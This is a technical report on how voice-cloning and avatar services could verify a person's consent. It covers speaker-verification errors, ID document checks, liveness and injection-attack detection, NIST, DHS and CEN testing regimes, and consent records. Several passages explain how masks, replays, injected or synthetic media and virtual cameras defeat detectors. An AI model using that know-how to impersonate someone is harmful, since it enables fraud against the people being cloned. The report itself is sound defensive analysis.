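Identical twins are the extreme case. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) reviews two older studies, both with small datasets. In one, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.4% for all speakers to 5.2% for twins. In the other, a commercial forensic system's EER rose from 0% to 11% for men and from 0.5% to 19.2% for women when the impostor was the speaker's twin rather than an unrelated person.

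Other relatives' voices can also be confused, especially those of siblings of the same gender and a similar age. In *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) point out that evaluations rarely account for this, since they report one average over millions of comparisons. They also tested whether speaker templates reveal that two different people are related. Their best method had an EER of 32.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the templates reflect some family resemblance. A low average error rate therefore gives limited reassurance if the person reading the narrator's consent statement might be the narrator's sister.

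Professional voice actors are especially relevant because people have commercial reasons to copy their voices. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) collected published samples of 1,168 Japanese voice actors and cut about 63 hours of speech into 56,568 clips of three to four seconds. Kato tested eight encoders and two combinations of them. Each encoder or combination was used to find the most similar other clip for every clip, and Kato counted an error if the match came from a different actor.

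The main combination of encoders was wrong 2.6% of the time when choosing among 497 actors. That figure understates the error, because the closest clip could come from the same recording. When Kato required clips of the same actor to come from a different recording, the error rate was 13.0%. More sophisticated scoring methods reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. With the same scoring, the error rate was zero for a comparison group reading sentences in a neutral style.

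A consent check compares only two samples, which is easier than picking one actor out of 497. Kato also measured one-to-one comparisons, and the EERs were still 6.6% for an encoder trained on Japanese voice actors and 10.9% for a common English-trained encoder. Both are well above 1%, the level that would rule out meeting the NIST limits.

Part of the reason is that trained voices resemble each other, but the main reason seems to be that each actor can speak in many voices. Kato cites a test by Yamamoto and colleagues, in which ten female voice actors read the same text in five character styles. The EER was 2.60% when both recordings used the same style and 25.10% when the styles differed. If the publisher wants to copy a voice that the narrator invented for one character, the narrator may have to give consent in that voice to pass the comparison.

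The difference in error rates between female and male actors also depended on the encoder. The English-trained encoder misidentified 24.5% of clips from female actors and 6.3% of clips from male actors. With the encoder trained on voice actors, the rates were 2.1% and 2.9%. Kato had gender labels for only 458 actors and could not isolate the cause, but the NIST demographic rule is meant to catch problems like the English-trained encoder's nearly fourfold gap. However, the better encoder was reportedly trained on visual-novel recordings that its developers used without the actors' consent. Kato recommends training a replacement on recordings that actors have agreed to share.

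Kato's experiments with clones address the related question of whether software can tell whose voice a clone copies. In one-to-one comparisons, a clone matched a randomly chosen innocent actor 2.8% of the time with the voice-actor encoder and 10.1% with the English one. It matched the innocent actor it most resembled between 8% and 43% of the time. As in the DHS finding, an average over random pairs understates the risk from a close resemblance. The clones also matched the actors they copied 93–99% of the time, so a voice comparison is nearly useless for telling a person from their clone.

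A service that wants to refuse requests for famous voices could search a list of them, which is a one-to-many comparison. A longer list makes a false match more likely. Kato searched a roster of about 1,100 actors using real recordings of 65 others who were not on it. The English-trained encoder wrongly found a match above the threshold 48.9% of the time, and the voice-actor encoder did so 17.5% of the time. Such a search could help a service decide which requests to review, but it would be a poor basis for automatic refusal. Temoshok and colleagues similarly say that, in identity proofing, a company can't turn someone away because of a one-to-many search until a person has reviewed the result.

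Human reviewers may not do much better with voices. Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of an online performer. When one recording in a pair was of the performer and the other of somebody else, 56% of the viewers judged them to be the same person, though the software separated the two easily. The experiment used a single performer and one trial per condition, so the evidence is preliminary, but it is a reason to be cautious about asking the publisher's staff whether the recording sounds like their narrator.

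### Adding an identity document

When permission comes from a written licence, the service also needs the subject's verified name, which an identity document can supply. Software compares the portrait on the document, such as a driving licence, with a new selfie, using the same templates-and-threshold method. If the service then compares the selfie with the footage the requester wants to copy, it can connect the name on the document to the face in the footage.

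Linking a person to a voice takes an extra step because ordinary identity documents include a photograph but no speech. The service needs a video of the person talking with their face visible. It can then compare the face with the document and the voice with the source material, provided that the face and voice in the video belong to the same person.

The DHS test of 16 current face comparison systems used 1,632 volunteers and three smartphone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met DHS's minimum requirements, and five met its stricter goals. Three wrongly rejected more than half of the pairs of images that showed the same person. Biometric Update reports that some systems struggled to find and crop the portrait on the document, but that taking the selfie was not a problem.

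The comparison also assumes that the document is genuine. If a fraudster puts their own photograph on a fake licence in the narrator's name, their selfie will match it, and a more accurate face system will only make the match more certain. Software that checks documents is much less reliable than software that compares faces. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that DHS tested seven document checkers in its 2025 round and none was robust. Only one met the target for keeping out fakes, and a different one met the target for accepting real documents.

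The NIST limits reflect this difference. The guideline by Temoshok and colleagues lets document-checking software accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents, while face-matching software may wrongly match different people's faces in at most one in 10,000 comparisons. The one-in-ten limit follows DHS's advice after an earlier round of testing, in which results varied with the phone and with the state that issued the document, as Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains. Trained staff can compare faces and inspect documents instead. The guideline requires companies to test those staff every year and recommends including photographs of relatives and twins in their training.

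A genuine identity document shows only that the holder has a certain name, which a celebrity may share with hundreds of people. The service still has to compare the holder's voice or face with the source material to find out whether they are the same person.

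## Testing whether a live person is present

An old recording of the narrator matches the source material as well as a new one does, and a clone may too. Services use presentation attack detection (PAD) to catch these and other substitutes for a live person, such as photographs and masks.

### Passive and active detection

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive from active detection. Passive software analyses an existing image, video or recording. For a face, it might look for the edge of a tablet or the flat texture of a printed photograph. Active software asks the person to do something during the capture, such as blink or turn their head, and checks the response. Both kinds typically produce a score and compare it with a threshold, as a biometric comparison does, so either can accept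 a fake or reject a live person.

Some devices have extra sensors that help. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) mention near-infrared light and depth sensors in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, NIST's test of face software. A cloning service that records through a web page will usually get only ordinary video.

Checks on voices can also be passive or active. Passive software searches the audio for traces of speech synthesis or of a loudspeaker. The fresh phrase that Speechify issues and the prompted action in YouTube's selfie are active checks. Reading OpenAI's fixed sentence is not an active check, so only passive analysis of the file could reveal an attack.

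Asking the speaker to read a fresh phrase guards against old recordings, but a speech model can still generate the phrase. Software that recognises synthetic speech can help detect this, but it doesn't guard against old recordings. For example, if a publisher submits a genuine recording in which the narrator consented to an earlier title, the software should correctly classify the speech as real. A voice check therefore needs both a fresh phrase and synthetic speech detection.

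### How a laboratory measures the errors

The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how laboratories should run and report a test, but it doesn't fix a list of attacks or a pass mark. The laboratory chooses a set of attack types, which ISO calls species. A species is a group of artefacts made in the same way from different people, so printed photographs of 20 volunteers are one species and silicone masks of the same volunteers are another. Testers present these artefacts to the system, and real people present themselves.

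Two rates describe the detector. "Bona fide" is ISO's term for a genuine presentation.

- Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), for one attack type = attacks of that type that the detector classifies as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type
- Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

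A high APCER is a security problem, while a high BPCER inconveniences honest users. Adjusting the threshold to lower one raises the other. Laboratories also have to decide how to score a system that returns no answer. Howard and colleagues counted these cases as rejections, reasoning that a failure is suspicious.

An average miss rate across all attack types can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector catches all 900 printed photographs in a laboratory test but misses 40 of 100 masks. The average miss rate is 4%, but the rate for masks is 40%, and a fraudster can use a mask every time. Adding another 1,000 photographs that the detector catches would halve the average without improving the detector. Reporting the miss rate for each attack type makes the weakness visible.

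A fraudster also has to get past the biometric comparison. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers both steps:

- IAPAR, for one attack type = attacks of that type that the whole system accepts as the targeted person ÷ all attacks of that type

If testers present 200 masks, each a copy of a particular person, and the detector classifies 30 of them as live faces, its APCER is 15%. If the comparison then rejects 20 of those 30 because they don't look enough like the person they copy, the system accepts 10 masks and its IAPAR is 5%. A laboratory has to measure the IAPAR directly. Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the comparison's match rate would assume that the two steps fail independently, but a carefully made mask is probably more likely to pass both.

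The voice comparison rejects few clones, since those in Kato's experiments nearly always matched the actors they copied. The IAPAR for cloned speech should therefore be almost as high as the APCER, and the system has to rely almost entirely on the detector to reject clones.

### What a limit of 7% means

For remote identity proofing, NIST (Temoshok et al.) requires presentation attack detection with an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%, tested according to the 2023 edition of the ISO standard. For log-ins, NIST requires detection for faces but only recommends that the system meet the 7% limit.

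To meet the limit, a system must accept fewer than 7% of the laboratory's attacks. Since ISO calculates IAPAR for each attack type, the limit probably applies to the type the system handles worst.

The 7% limit applies to the share of attacks that succeed, so the share of accepted people who are fraudsters depends on how many fraudsters apply. If 20 of 10,000 requests are attacks and 7% of attacks succeed, one or two fraudulent requests get through. If 2,000 are attacks, about 140 get through.

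The 7% figure is for a single attempt, so a service that allows unlimited attempts gets less protection than it suggests. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who made five would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an artefact that fails once will often fail again and one that works will often keep working, but repeated attempts still raise the chance above 7%.

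The limit is 700 times NIST's 1-in-10,000 limit on false matches, probably because it is much harder to stop somebody who is trying to imitate another person.

### What a clean result proves

Vendors often report that a laboratory made a few hundred attacks and none succeeded, but a system that accepts a small share of attacks can also produce this result. If a system's true acceptance rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3 ÷ n.

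If the 300 attempts covered six attack types, with 50 attempts each, the upper limit for any single type would be 5.8%, not 1%, which is just inside the NIST limit of 7%. One success in those 50 attempts would raise the upper limit to about 9%. A laboratory needs at least 42 attempts of a given type, all unsuccessful, to say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 7%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the evidence when they all come from a few people and artefacts. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test under the ISO standard that used 150 attacks and 50 genuine samples from six people. If every attack had failed, the formula would give an upper limit of 2%, but 150 attempts on six faces provide less evidence than 150 attempts on 150 faces.

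For an attack type that the laboratory did not test, n is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 whatever p is. The clean result is therefore just as likely whether the system stops all such attacks or none, and more attempts of the six original types would not change this.

### Independent tests of face systems

The newest independent results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held in 2025. According to Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part, the test of attack detection involved 645 volunteers and three smartphone models. DHS sorted the attacks by effort into class A (printouts and screen replays), class B (such as masks and cut-out photographs) and class C (attacks that needed specialised hardware or more money).

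Only two of the 18 systems met DHS's minimum on every measure. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users, but only Paravision's also stopped enough attacks. Paravision's system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected about 0.5% of genuine users. Paravision says the next-best passive system missed about eight times as many attacks. That would be roughly 14%, or twice the NIST limit, although a face comparison would have stopped some of those attacks.

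Three of the six active systems stopped enough attacks to meet the security minimum, compared with only one in 12 passive systems. One of the three, from Idemia Public Security, missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. It took 23 seconds, compared with 2.3 for Paravision's passive system. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the 5% that DHS allows. Paravision argues that passive detection is no longer the weaker option, but its result supports this only for its own product.

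The results by class also show that a single figure per system is not enough, because a detector that stops expensive attacks may still miss cheap ones. The vendor Aware entered one active and one passive system. According to Aware, in Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and the passive one blocked every attack in class C. The passive system did not meet the minimum for stopping attacks, so the attacks it missed must have been in the cheaper classes.

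An earlier DHS test, with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, found a similar spread. Biometric Update reports that two of six active systems and two of 15 passive ones stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of printouts and screen replays, while the worst missed 88%. The active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users. They wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over.

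Lighting also affects how often these systems reject genuine users. Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers in September 2024 and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, which vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. The benchmark was a rejection rate below 3% on the worst of three phones. Seven systems met it under office lighting with a member of staff guiding the volunteer, four met it when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one met it in near darkness. One system rejected nobody under office lighting but 66% of people in low light on one of the phones.

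Howard and colleagues tested no attacks, so their results concern only honest users. The results still matter for security because a company that gets many customer complaints has a reason to loosen its threshold.

NIST's evaluation is older but larger. Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms that 45 developers submitted in early 2023. The images included about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. NIST kept the images secret so that developers couldn't train on them. It later named the attack types that several developers could detect well and withheld descriptions of the others. The table shows the best result for each type when the fraudster impersonates someone. The best algorithm differs between rows and sometimes between columns, so no single product achieved all of these figures.

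| Attack type | Attack images | Attacks missed, when the algorithm rejects 1% of genuine images | Genuine images rejected, when the algorithm misses 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, close-up | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
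| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

The best algorithms caught almost all familiar attacks, but on one undisclosed type even they missed about one attack in eight. To cut that to one in 100, the service would have to reject a fifth of genuine users. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms outperformed the best single one on every impersonation type, which suggests that different algorithms detect different clues. The zero for silicone masks comes from only 207 images, so by the formula above the true miss rate could still be about 1.4%.

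This test used stored images and did not cover active detection, special sensors, or injection attacks, which bypass the sensor to insert media. Products have had more than three years to improve since then, but the 2025 DHS results suggest that most passive ones still need much more work.

### Tests on synthetic speech

For voices, the main independent benchmark is ASVspoof, a series of open challenges in which research teams try to separate real speech from fake. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest round, which has one track for detectors alone and another for detectors combined with speaker comparison. The second track is close to what IAPAR measures, because a fake has to sound both real and like the right person to pass.

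ASVspoof 5 is designed to test detectors on unseen attacks. According to *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026), teams train on eight kinds of attack and tune on eight others, and the organisers score them on a further 16. No speaker appears in more than one of the three sets. Teams may use only the official training data under the "closed" rules and have more freedom under the "open" rules.

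The final 16 attacks include text-to-speech, which turns writing into speech, and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) explains that they also include adversarial attacks, which use audio altered to mislead detection software. The organisers compressed both real and fake speech in various ways to imitate phone calls and stored files.

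The attacks badly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the teams' entries did substantially better. In a second paper, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) analyse entries from 53 teams. Many worked well, but performance fell under adversarial attacks and when neural networks had compressed the audio. The weakness with compressed audio is a problem for a cloning service, because recordings are routinely compressed when sent over the internet, and compression doesn't indicate fraud.

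*XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes existing detectors as generalising poorly and tending to overfit, learning quirks of the training examples instead of what fakes have in common. The ASVspoof design exposes this fault well, but a company would miss it by testing its detector only on fakes from the same speech models that produced the fakes in its training data.

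ASVspoof 5 provides little evidence about replay detection, however, because its attacks consist of generated or altered speech. A detector could do very well in the challenge and still accept a genuine old recording played through a loudspeaker. The challenge also sets no pass mark comparable to NIST's 7%, so a good ranking doesn't show that a product would meet NIST's limit.

### How far the method carries over to synthetic media

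The ISO method applies whatever the fake is made of. A laboratory can count missed clones as easily as missed masks, and the reasons for separating attack types and testing honest users apply to both. The hard part is deciding what counts as an attack type and how long a result stays valid.

Speech models change every few months, and each may leave different traces, whereas a silicone mask from 2023 is much the same object today. If a laboratory treats "synthetic speech" as one type of attack, a detector can pass by catching the output of old models that it recognises easily. If the laboratory treats each model as a separate type, its list is out of date as soon as a company releases another one. ASVspoof holds back attacks that the developers have never seen, which seems better than using a fixed list, but it can still only sample from models that exist when the organisers build the test.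 A cloning service has an advantage because it can include the output of its own newest model among the attacks and repeat the test with each release.

The problem is somewhat smaller for faces, at least when the fake has to be shown to a real camera. If someone plays a synthetic video of the narrator on a tablet, a detector that recognises screens can catch it however realistic the face is, so results for screen replays carry over reasonably well to synthetic video. However, in the NIST results, every algorithm made more errors on close-up images, which left out the frame of the photo or tablet and the person's hands. Some detectors apparently rely on the surroundings as well as the face.

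There is less evidence about active checks, which ask the person to do something. Asking someone to turn their head is a sound defence against a printed photograph, and a recorded video can't respond to an unpredictable prompt, but software that animates a face in real time might. The DHS classes describe physical objects such as printouts and masks, so a good score in that test is weak evidence that a check would detect synthetic faces that respond to instructions.

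Temoshok and colleagues require staff on video calls to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to pass an object between the camera and their face. They present this as a way to increase the chance of noticing a fake, not as proof that the person is real. They also warn that presentation attack detection gives only some protection against injection attacks. These attacks don't put a tablet, mask or loudspeaker in front of the device, so many of the clues the detectors look for are missing.

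## Testing whether the recording comes from a real camera or microphone

Laboratories that test presentation attack detection assume that a working camera or microphone captured the data the software analyses. An injection attack violates this assumption by replacing the captured data before analysis. Injection attack detection (IAD) is the automated search for signs of such a replacement.

### Why a presentation-attack test misses it

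ISO's framework identifies nine points at which someone could interfere with a biometric system. The first is in front of the sensor, and the second is the data that leaves it. The ISO/IEC 30107 series covers only the first, according to the introduction to the European specification on injection attacks, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Laboratories that follow the series don't test attacks on the data leaving the sensor, so a product can stop every attack in such a test without being tested against an injected file.

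A liveness system's good results against screens don't carry over well to injection. Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that good liveness systems easily notice a screen in front of a camera, but an injected video involves no screen and loses little or no picture quality. Carta directs the testing laboratory CLR Labs and edited the European specification.

Injected media can be produced live or prepared in advance. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), which proposes a way to detect software that imitates a camera, describes both cases. In one, the impostor sends previously prepared images or video of the target. In the other, a real camera films the impostor, and software swaps in the target's face before the video reaches the service. The service then receives the wrong face even though a live person is in front of a real camera.

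Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, another testing laboratory, says in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* that injection attacks are slightly harder to start than presentation attacks but scale in a way that presentation attacks do not. Once attackers have a route into the data stream, they can reuse it for any number of faces or voices, whereas a mask works for only one target.

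### What NIST requires and what it recommends

Section 3.14 of the identity-proofing guideline by Temoshok and colleagues covers injection attacks and forged media. It applies to any company that checks people's faces or documents remotely, and it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

| Aim | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A real capture device | Controls that raise confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, such as detecting a virtual camera or a tampered phone | Authenticating the sensor, or device attestation |
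| Unforged media | Analysing everything submitted for signs of forgery; testing image-analysis software on available fakes and genuine media; documenting which fakes the company used and what share the software missed | Passive detection in every capture scenario; searching for signatures of known generative tools; manual review to catch errors |
| Safe transmission | Authenticated protected channels | None |
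| Video calls with staff | Training staff to notice lag, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone; making random requests of the applicant | None |

The requirement to document missed fakes is weak because NIST sets no maximum. The company must miss fewer than 7% of presentation attacks, but for forged media it could document that its software misses 40% of fakes and still satisfy this part of the guideline. The figure also covers only fakes that the company could obtain for its test. The company must give the results to organisations that rely on its checks, but only if they ask. A cloning service that buys identity checks from a specialist should therefore ask for them.

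An encrypted connection can stop an outsider from swapping the narrator's video on its way to the service, but it doesn't stop a requester from replacing the video on their own device.

Writing for NIST, Temoshok and colleagues say that all types of remote identity proofing, including video calls with trained staff, are vulnerable to these attacks in some way. They say that live capture and presentation attack detection make injection harder but are "not sufficient to address all possible cases".

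### Device attestation

In device attestation, a phone or computer sends the service signed evidence about its hardware and software. The service checks the signature and might learn, for example, that its app is running unmodified on a recognised model of phone. This is more direct than searching a video for flaws, because it doesn't depend on how realistic a fake looks.

Attestation doesn't show what was in front of the camera. An attested phone pointed at a tablet will produce a genuine recording of the tablet's screen, so the service still needs presentation attack detection.

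Attestation could start in the camera's built-in software. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many webcams and built-in cameras are still unprotected, and the experts expect customer demand rather than regulation to change that. A service that required attested cameras today would turn away many honest people with ordinary equipment, which may be why NIST recommends attestation but doesn't require it.

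### What the European specification tests

CEN, the European standards committee, published CEN/TS 18099 in November 2024. In mid-2026 it was still the only working specification for testing resistance to injection, according to Biometric Update. It separates defences meant to detect that something has replaced the sensor's output from those meant to detect that the media itself is false.

CEN sells the full text, but the draft that the French standards body put to ISO in 2024, ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), has nearly the same chapters. Carta confirms that the published version has the same three grades, with different amounts of testing for each. The draft sets these minimums:

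| Grade | Kinds of false media | Ways of injecting them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Developer's own assessment, or two to three days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | 10 | 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | 15 | 3 | 30 person-days |

A vendor can reach the Basic grade without anyone attacking its product, so a claim of conformity that omits the grade means very little.

Testers must include attacks that are missing from the developer's own list of threats. They first try to inject any data into the stream. If they can't do this in the time available, the draft lets them skip the tests with false media. A product that passes this way has proved hard to inject into, but its ability to recognise a deepfake is untested.

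When an attack succeeds and the testers can repeat it, they score its difficulty. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, assigns points for time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to samples of the target, and how closely anyone is watching. The testers score each item twice, once for developing the attack and once for repeating it.

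Suppose a proficient attacker needs six days to develop an attack and half a day to repeat it, with ordinary equipment, public information, easy access to the product and nobody watching. Time scores 3 + 3 and skill scores 2 + 2, for a total of 10, just enough to count as a "basic" attack. Samples of the target's face or voice add nothing, because the drafters consider them easy to collect, but an iris image that needs the target's full cooperation would add 16. Zero is the right score for cloning, because the requester has to supply recordings of the subject anyway.

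A product tested at the Substantial grade fails if any repeatable attack scoring 39 or less gets through. If an attack scoring 40 or more succeeds, the product still passes, and the laboratory treats the weakness as a residual risk. An attack's score drops as the necessary skill becomes less rare, according to David Yambay of iBeta, a laboratory that sells these tests, in Biometric Update's sponsored post *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An attack treated as a residual risk during testing could therefore score 39 or less a year later.

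Testing for injection attacks differs from testing for presentation attacks. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, Andrew Hughes, a member of the ISO committee, explains that biometric testers estimate how likely an attack is to work, while security testers check whether they can get in. A product fails the injection test if testers find one attack that works repeatably, which is stricter than allowing up to 7% of attacks to succeed. But the test doesn't give a success rate, and the rule of 3 ÷ n doesn't apply, because the testers are looking for a weakness rather than sampling from a fixed set of attacks.

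The working draft asks testers to measure how often the system rejects honest users, based on at least 300 legitimate transactions. It recommends a rejection rate of no more than 15%, three times what DHS allowed in its tests of liveness detection.

### What the specification leaves out

CEN excludes presentation attacks and the seven other points where someone could interfere with the system. It also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so passing doesn't show that the cryptography behind device attestation is secure. The ISO drafts highly recommend also testing a complete system against the presentation-attack standard.

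*Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, a July 2025 paper on Europe's planned digital identity wallets by the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, says that CEN/TS 18099 needs more technical detail and that test specifications are neither widely available nor consistent across Europe. Two laboratories could therefore award the same grade after rather different tests. Outsiders may not be able to compare the tests, because the ISO drafts let the developer keep the laboratory's report private.

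### The current edition and the international standard

The current edition of CEN/TS 18099 is CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), which a standards shop still listed as the latest in May 2026. Trade articles sometimes give the year as 2025, probably because national bodies put their own dates on the same text. DIN (2025) published the German version, and SIS (2026) approved a Swedish one with an identical scope. CEN approved the specification provisionally in October 2024, for an initial three years, and planned to ask its members after two years whether to make it a full European standard.

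ISO and its partner body IEC are using the CEN text as the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. The 2024 proposal aimed for publication in July 2027, and Hughes expected a stable draft by January 2026. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the project as a working draft whose comment period had closed. In a sponsored post that month, iBeta repeated the 2027 date but said many points were under discussion. In July, experts were still discussing a minimum list of injection methods for testers to use. Publication in 2027 is possible, but the project seems to be running late.

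A separate project, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would set out how to test and report deepfake detection in biometric systems. In June 2026 it was at an even earlier stage.

### Results so far

Several vendors have passed independent tests. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that CLR Labs certified Unissey's face system at the Substantial grade in 2025. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia Public Security's face system blocked every injection attack in an assessment by the laboratory BixeLab in October 2026. The same company's active liveness system had missed 3.3% of the physical attacks in the DHS test, so a vendor's results can differ between the two kinds of attack. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification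 across PAD and IAD standards*, reports that the identity company ShareID holds certificates for both.

A pass applies only to the version the laboratory tested. Persona (2026), an identity company, announced a High result in November for its Android software kit, which developers build into their apps. That result is not evidence about an iPhone app or web page that carries Persona's name.

None of these announcements allows a comparison of error rates like the one DHS published for liveness systems. Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell the defence. One of them, iProov (2026), says that injection attacks on iOS grew by 740% in 2025, and Carta quotes an iProov figure of 783% for 2024. Without the starting numbers, readers can't tell whether attacks grew from ten or ten million. The figures also count attacks that iProov noticed, so they don't show how many succeeded.

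### Uploads, browsers, apps and video calls

The ISO working draft defines an injection attack as replacing the sample that the system's own capture device collected. OpenAI accepts consent recordings as uploaded files, so when the audiobook publisher submits one, the check has no capture device, and a synthetic recording is not an injection attack. Detecting virtual cameras or attesting devices can't help, and most of what CEN/TS 18099 tests is irrelevant. The same applies to Speechify and other services that accept files, and to customers whom HeyGen and ElevenLabs allow to submit them.

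Such a service can still analyse the file for signs of forgery, issue a fresh phrase, and check whether it has received the same recording before. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, an older survey, describes systems that check for repeats using audio fingerprints, on the principle that nobody produces exactly the same speech signal twice. A service that kept fingerprints could catch a publisher who resubmits the consent recording from an earlier title, but not one who sends an old recording for the first time.

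Live capture in a browser is better, since there is at least a capture step to protect, but according to the ISO working draft, developers can control a phone's camera from an app more closely than a webcam from a web page. An app can also get unprocessed images and read other sensors such as the accelerometer, which a service could compare with the movement in the video. Together with attestation, these features make a mobile app the strongest option when no staff are watching. Installing one would take the narrator a few minutes, which seems reasonable for a clone that may last for years. D-ID and the *Alania-2* service record in a browser instead.

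The draft also explains how to make prompts useful against injection. The server, not the user's device, should choose the prompts and encrypt them in transit so that nobody can read or change them early. Having more than a hundred possible sequences makes attacks prepared in advance impractical, and *Alania-2* has three million sentences. Against fakes that respond live, the draft relies on software that finds flaws, and says that such fakes usually have many. The July 2024 draft already contained this passage, and generated speech and video have improved a lot since then.

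On a video call, a trained employee can make requests that no designer anticipated and ask the narrator what they think they are agreeing to. There is less evidence that this stops injection. ANSSI and BSI warn that injected media may get past both people and software. In the ISO scoring, a remote operator overseeing the check adds only five points to the difficulty of an attack, so the example above would rise from 10 to 15 and still count as basic. If a guard is in the same room and checks thoroughly, a laboratory can rate the attack as not practical.

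### Microphones and speech

Most services in this field need to check a voice, but the tests were designed mainly around faces. Carta says CEN/TS 18099 can apply to voice recognition but mainly targets face recognition for now. The ISO working draft lists synthetic, converted and mimicked voices among the media that someone might inject, but its examples of how an injection happens mostly concern cameras. Every announced result above that names a biometric is for faces.

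NIST's requirements also focus more on images than on sound. The requirement to analyse submitted media covers "all digital media", which should include sound, but the requirement to test the software refers to image analysis and to forged images and videos. The signs that staff learn to look for are also mostly visual, and a suspicious delay is almost the only one they could use on a voice call.

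The ASVspoof 5 challenge partly fills the gap because its fakes are audio files that nobody played through a loudspeaker, so they resemble injected speech more than a presentation attack. In CEN's terms, the challenge tests whether software can recognise false media, but not whether it can tell that the audio bypassed the microphone. The service would still need to ask for a new phrase to catch a genuine old recording.

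A voice-cloning service could ask for video instead of sound alone, as the avatar companies do, and choose a supplier whose face system has passed at the High grade. That would be better evidence that the picture is genuine, but the test doesn't cover the soundtrack, which is what the service copies.

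## Recording what was agreed and applying it to each use

Even if the publisher's request passes every test described so far, whether the narrator agreed depends on what they thought they were doing.

Log-in systems have a small version of this problem. A phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while they are reading the news, so a match doesn't show that they wanted to log in. In these cases NIST also requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button. Its general test for authentication intent is whether the user has to respond to each request.

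The equivalent for a cloning service is a statement agreeing to the copying, which the narrator makes in answer to a particular request.

People can give explicit approval without thinking. NIST no longer accepts one kind of phone approval, in which the user compares two codes and then confirms, because people may approve without comparing them. Some attackers also send repeated requests until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between devices. A cloning service could similarly have the narrator say the publisher's name and the book's title, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than tapping "I agree".

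### What the record needs

The service then has to store the terms in a form that it can check later. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes checking every use against the purpose, channel, duration and form of use that the person permitted. A record for the narrator might look like this:

| Item | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whose voice it is, and which clone the record covers | The narrator, with the consent recording and the clone's identifier |
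| Purpose | What the clone may say | The text of one named audiobook |
| Channel | Where the result may appear | Audiobook shops, but not advertisements |
| Duration | When permission ends | Two years after the narrator agrees |
| Permitted users | Who may operate the clone | The publisher's own staff |
| Withdrawal | Whether the subject has withdrawn, and what then stops | No new audio, though copies already sold remain in circulation |

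Licence records can easily omit who may use the likeness. Those Ren wrote for an experiment list the subject, purpose and dates but not the permitted users, so any company could have relied on them.

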